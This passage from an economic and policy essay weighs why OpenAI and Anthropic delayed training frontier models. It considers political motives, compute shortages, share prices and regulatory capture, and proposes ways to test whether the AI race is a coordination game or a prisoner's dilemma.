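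The companies may also have had political motives. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the White House meeting, and Anthropic announced its delay when power in Washington was about to change hands and calls for restrictions were growing. Voluntary restraint might persuade lawmakers that they don't need to act. This explanation fits Anthropic less well, because Amodei asked for binding rules in the same essay. But a company that expects a law anyway has reason to help write it.

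OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui reports that heavy use of its Astra model had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A lab in that position gives up less by pausing training if it can use the same chips to serve customers. No public evidence shows that OpenAI moved chips from training to customers, and Heath reports that it moved resources into safety in August, which suggests at least one other use for the chips.

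The stock market may matter as well. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, citing Reuters, reports that the shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 early that day, after briefly falling below their initial price of $83 the week before. Investors apparently didn't see the news as a disaster. They may have expected the delay to cost little, or liked the prospect of rules that would slow Anthropic's rivals, but one morning's trading isn't enough to tell which. OpenAI put off its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", in Altman's words. Staying private would also spare it from explaining its pauses to public shareholders.

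Critics say that AI companies want coordination because it protects them from competition. Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win regulation that would favour it, and Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture". Economic theory lends the critics' argument some support. Firms in a Tullock contest all gain if they cut their effort together, so they would welcome a joint slowdown even if their technology were harmless.

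Whether a rule protects incumbents depends on which companies it burdens most. An audit that costs every developer the same amount is a greater burden for a small company than for a large one. A waiting period that applies only to models well beyond the current frontier holds back the leaders while followers catch up. Limits on the size of training runs can also help followers, unless the limits prevent anyone from overtaking the companies already ahead. A company might support such rules both because it is worried about safety and because they are good for its business.

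### What would tell these explanations apart

Amodei has said that Anthropic will postpone training further if necessary. If the company publishes the security and alignment standards its next model has to meet, outsiders can check whether it restarts training because it has met them or because January has arrived. A longer delay while a rival was releasing better models would be much stronger evidence that Anthropic puts safety ahead of speed.

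The other labs' responses matter as much. If they postpone comparable training runs without being prompted by a law or an accident of their own, the race looks like a coordination game in which somebody had to move first. If they use the six weeks to get ahead, it looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. If they don't respond, the result would be harder to interpret, because rivals may not notice a loss of only two or three days' progress.

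It would be easier to tell the two games apart if inspectors could confirm every lab's pace but nobody could punish a lab for speeding up. Labs in a coordination game could accept that arrangement, but labs in a one-off dilemma would still want to speed up. In a repeated race, the threat of ending the arrangement could be enough to deter labs, so inspectors would have to look at what happened after a first violation.

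Embedded evaluators could test whether a shortage of computing power is a good explanation by recording how chips are used during a pause. It is if most of them serve customers, but not if most run safety experiments. Evaluators could also compare how long labs test models when a rival's release is imminent and when it isn't. Shorter tests before a rival's launch would be direct evidence that competition reduces safety, provided they also caught fewer of the dangerous behaviours that researchers had planted.

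Lawmakers could test whether the leading labs support safety rules to protect themselves from newcomers by offering them a rule that binds only the most capable models. A company that wants such protection should oppose the rule, while one mainly worried about the most capable models should accept it even if followers gain ground. If labs begin to pause for longer when a rival catches up quickly and shows that leads don't last, and not only after accidents, they are responding to the size of the prize.
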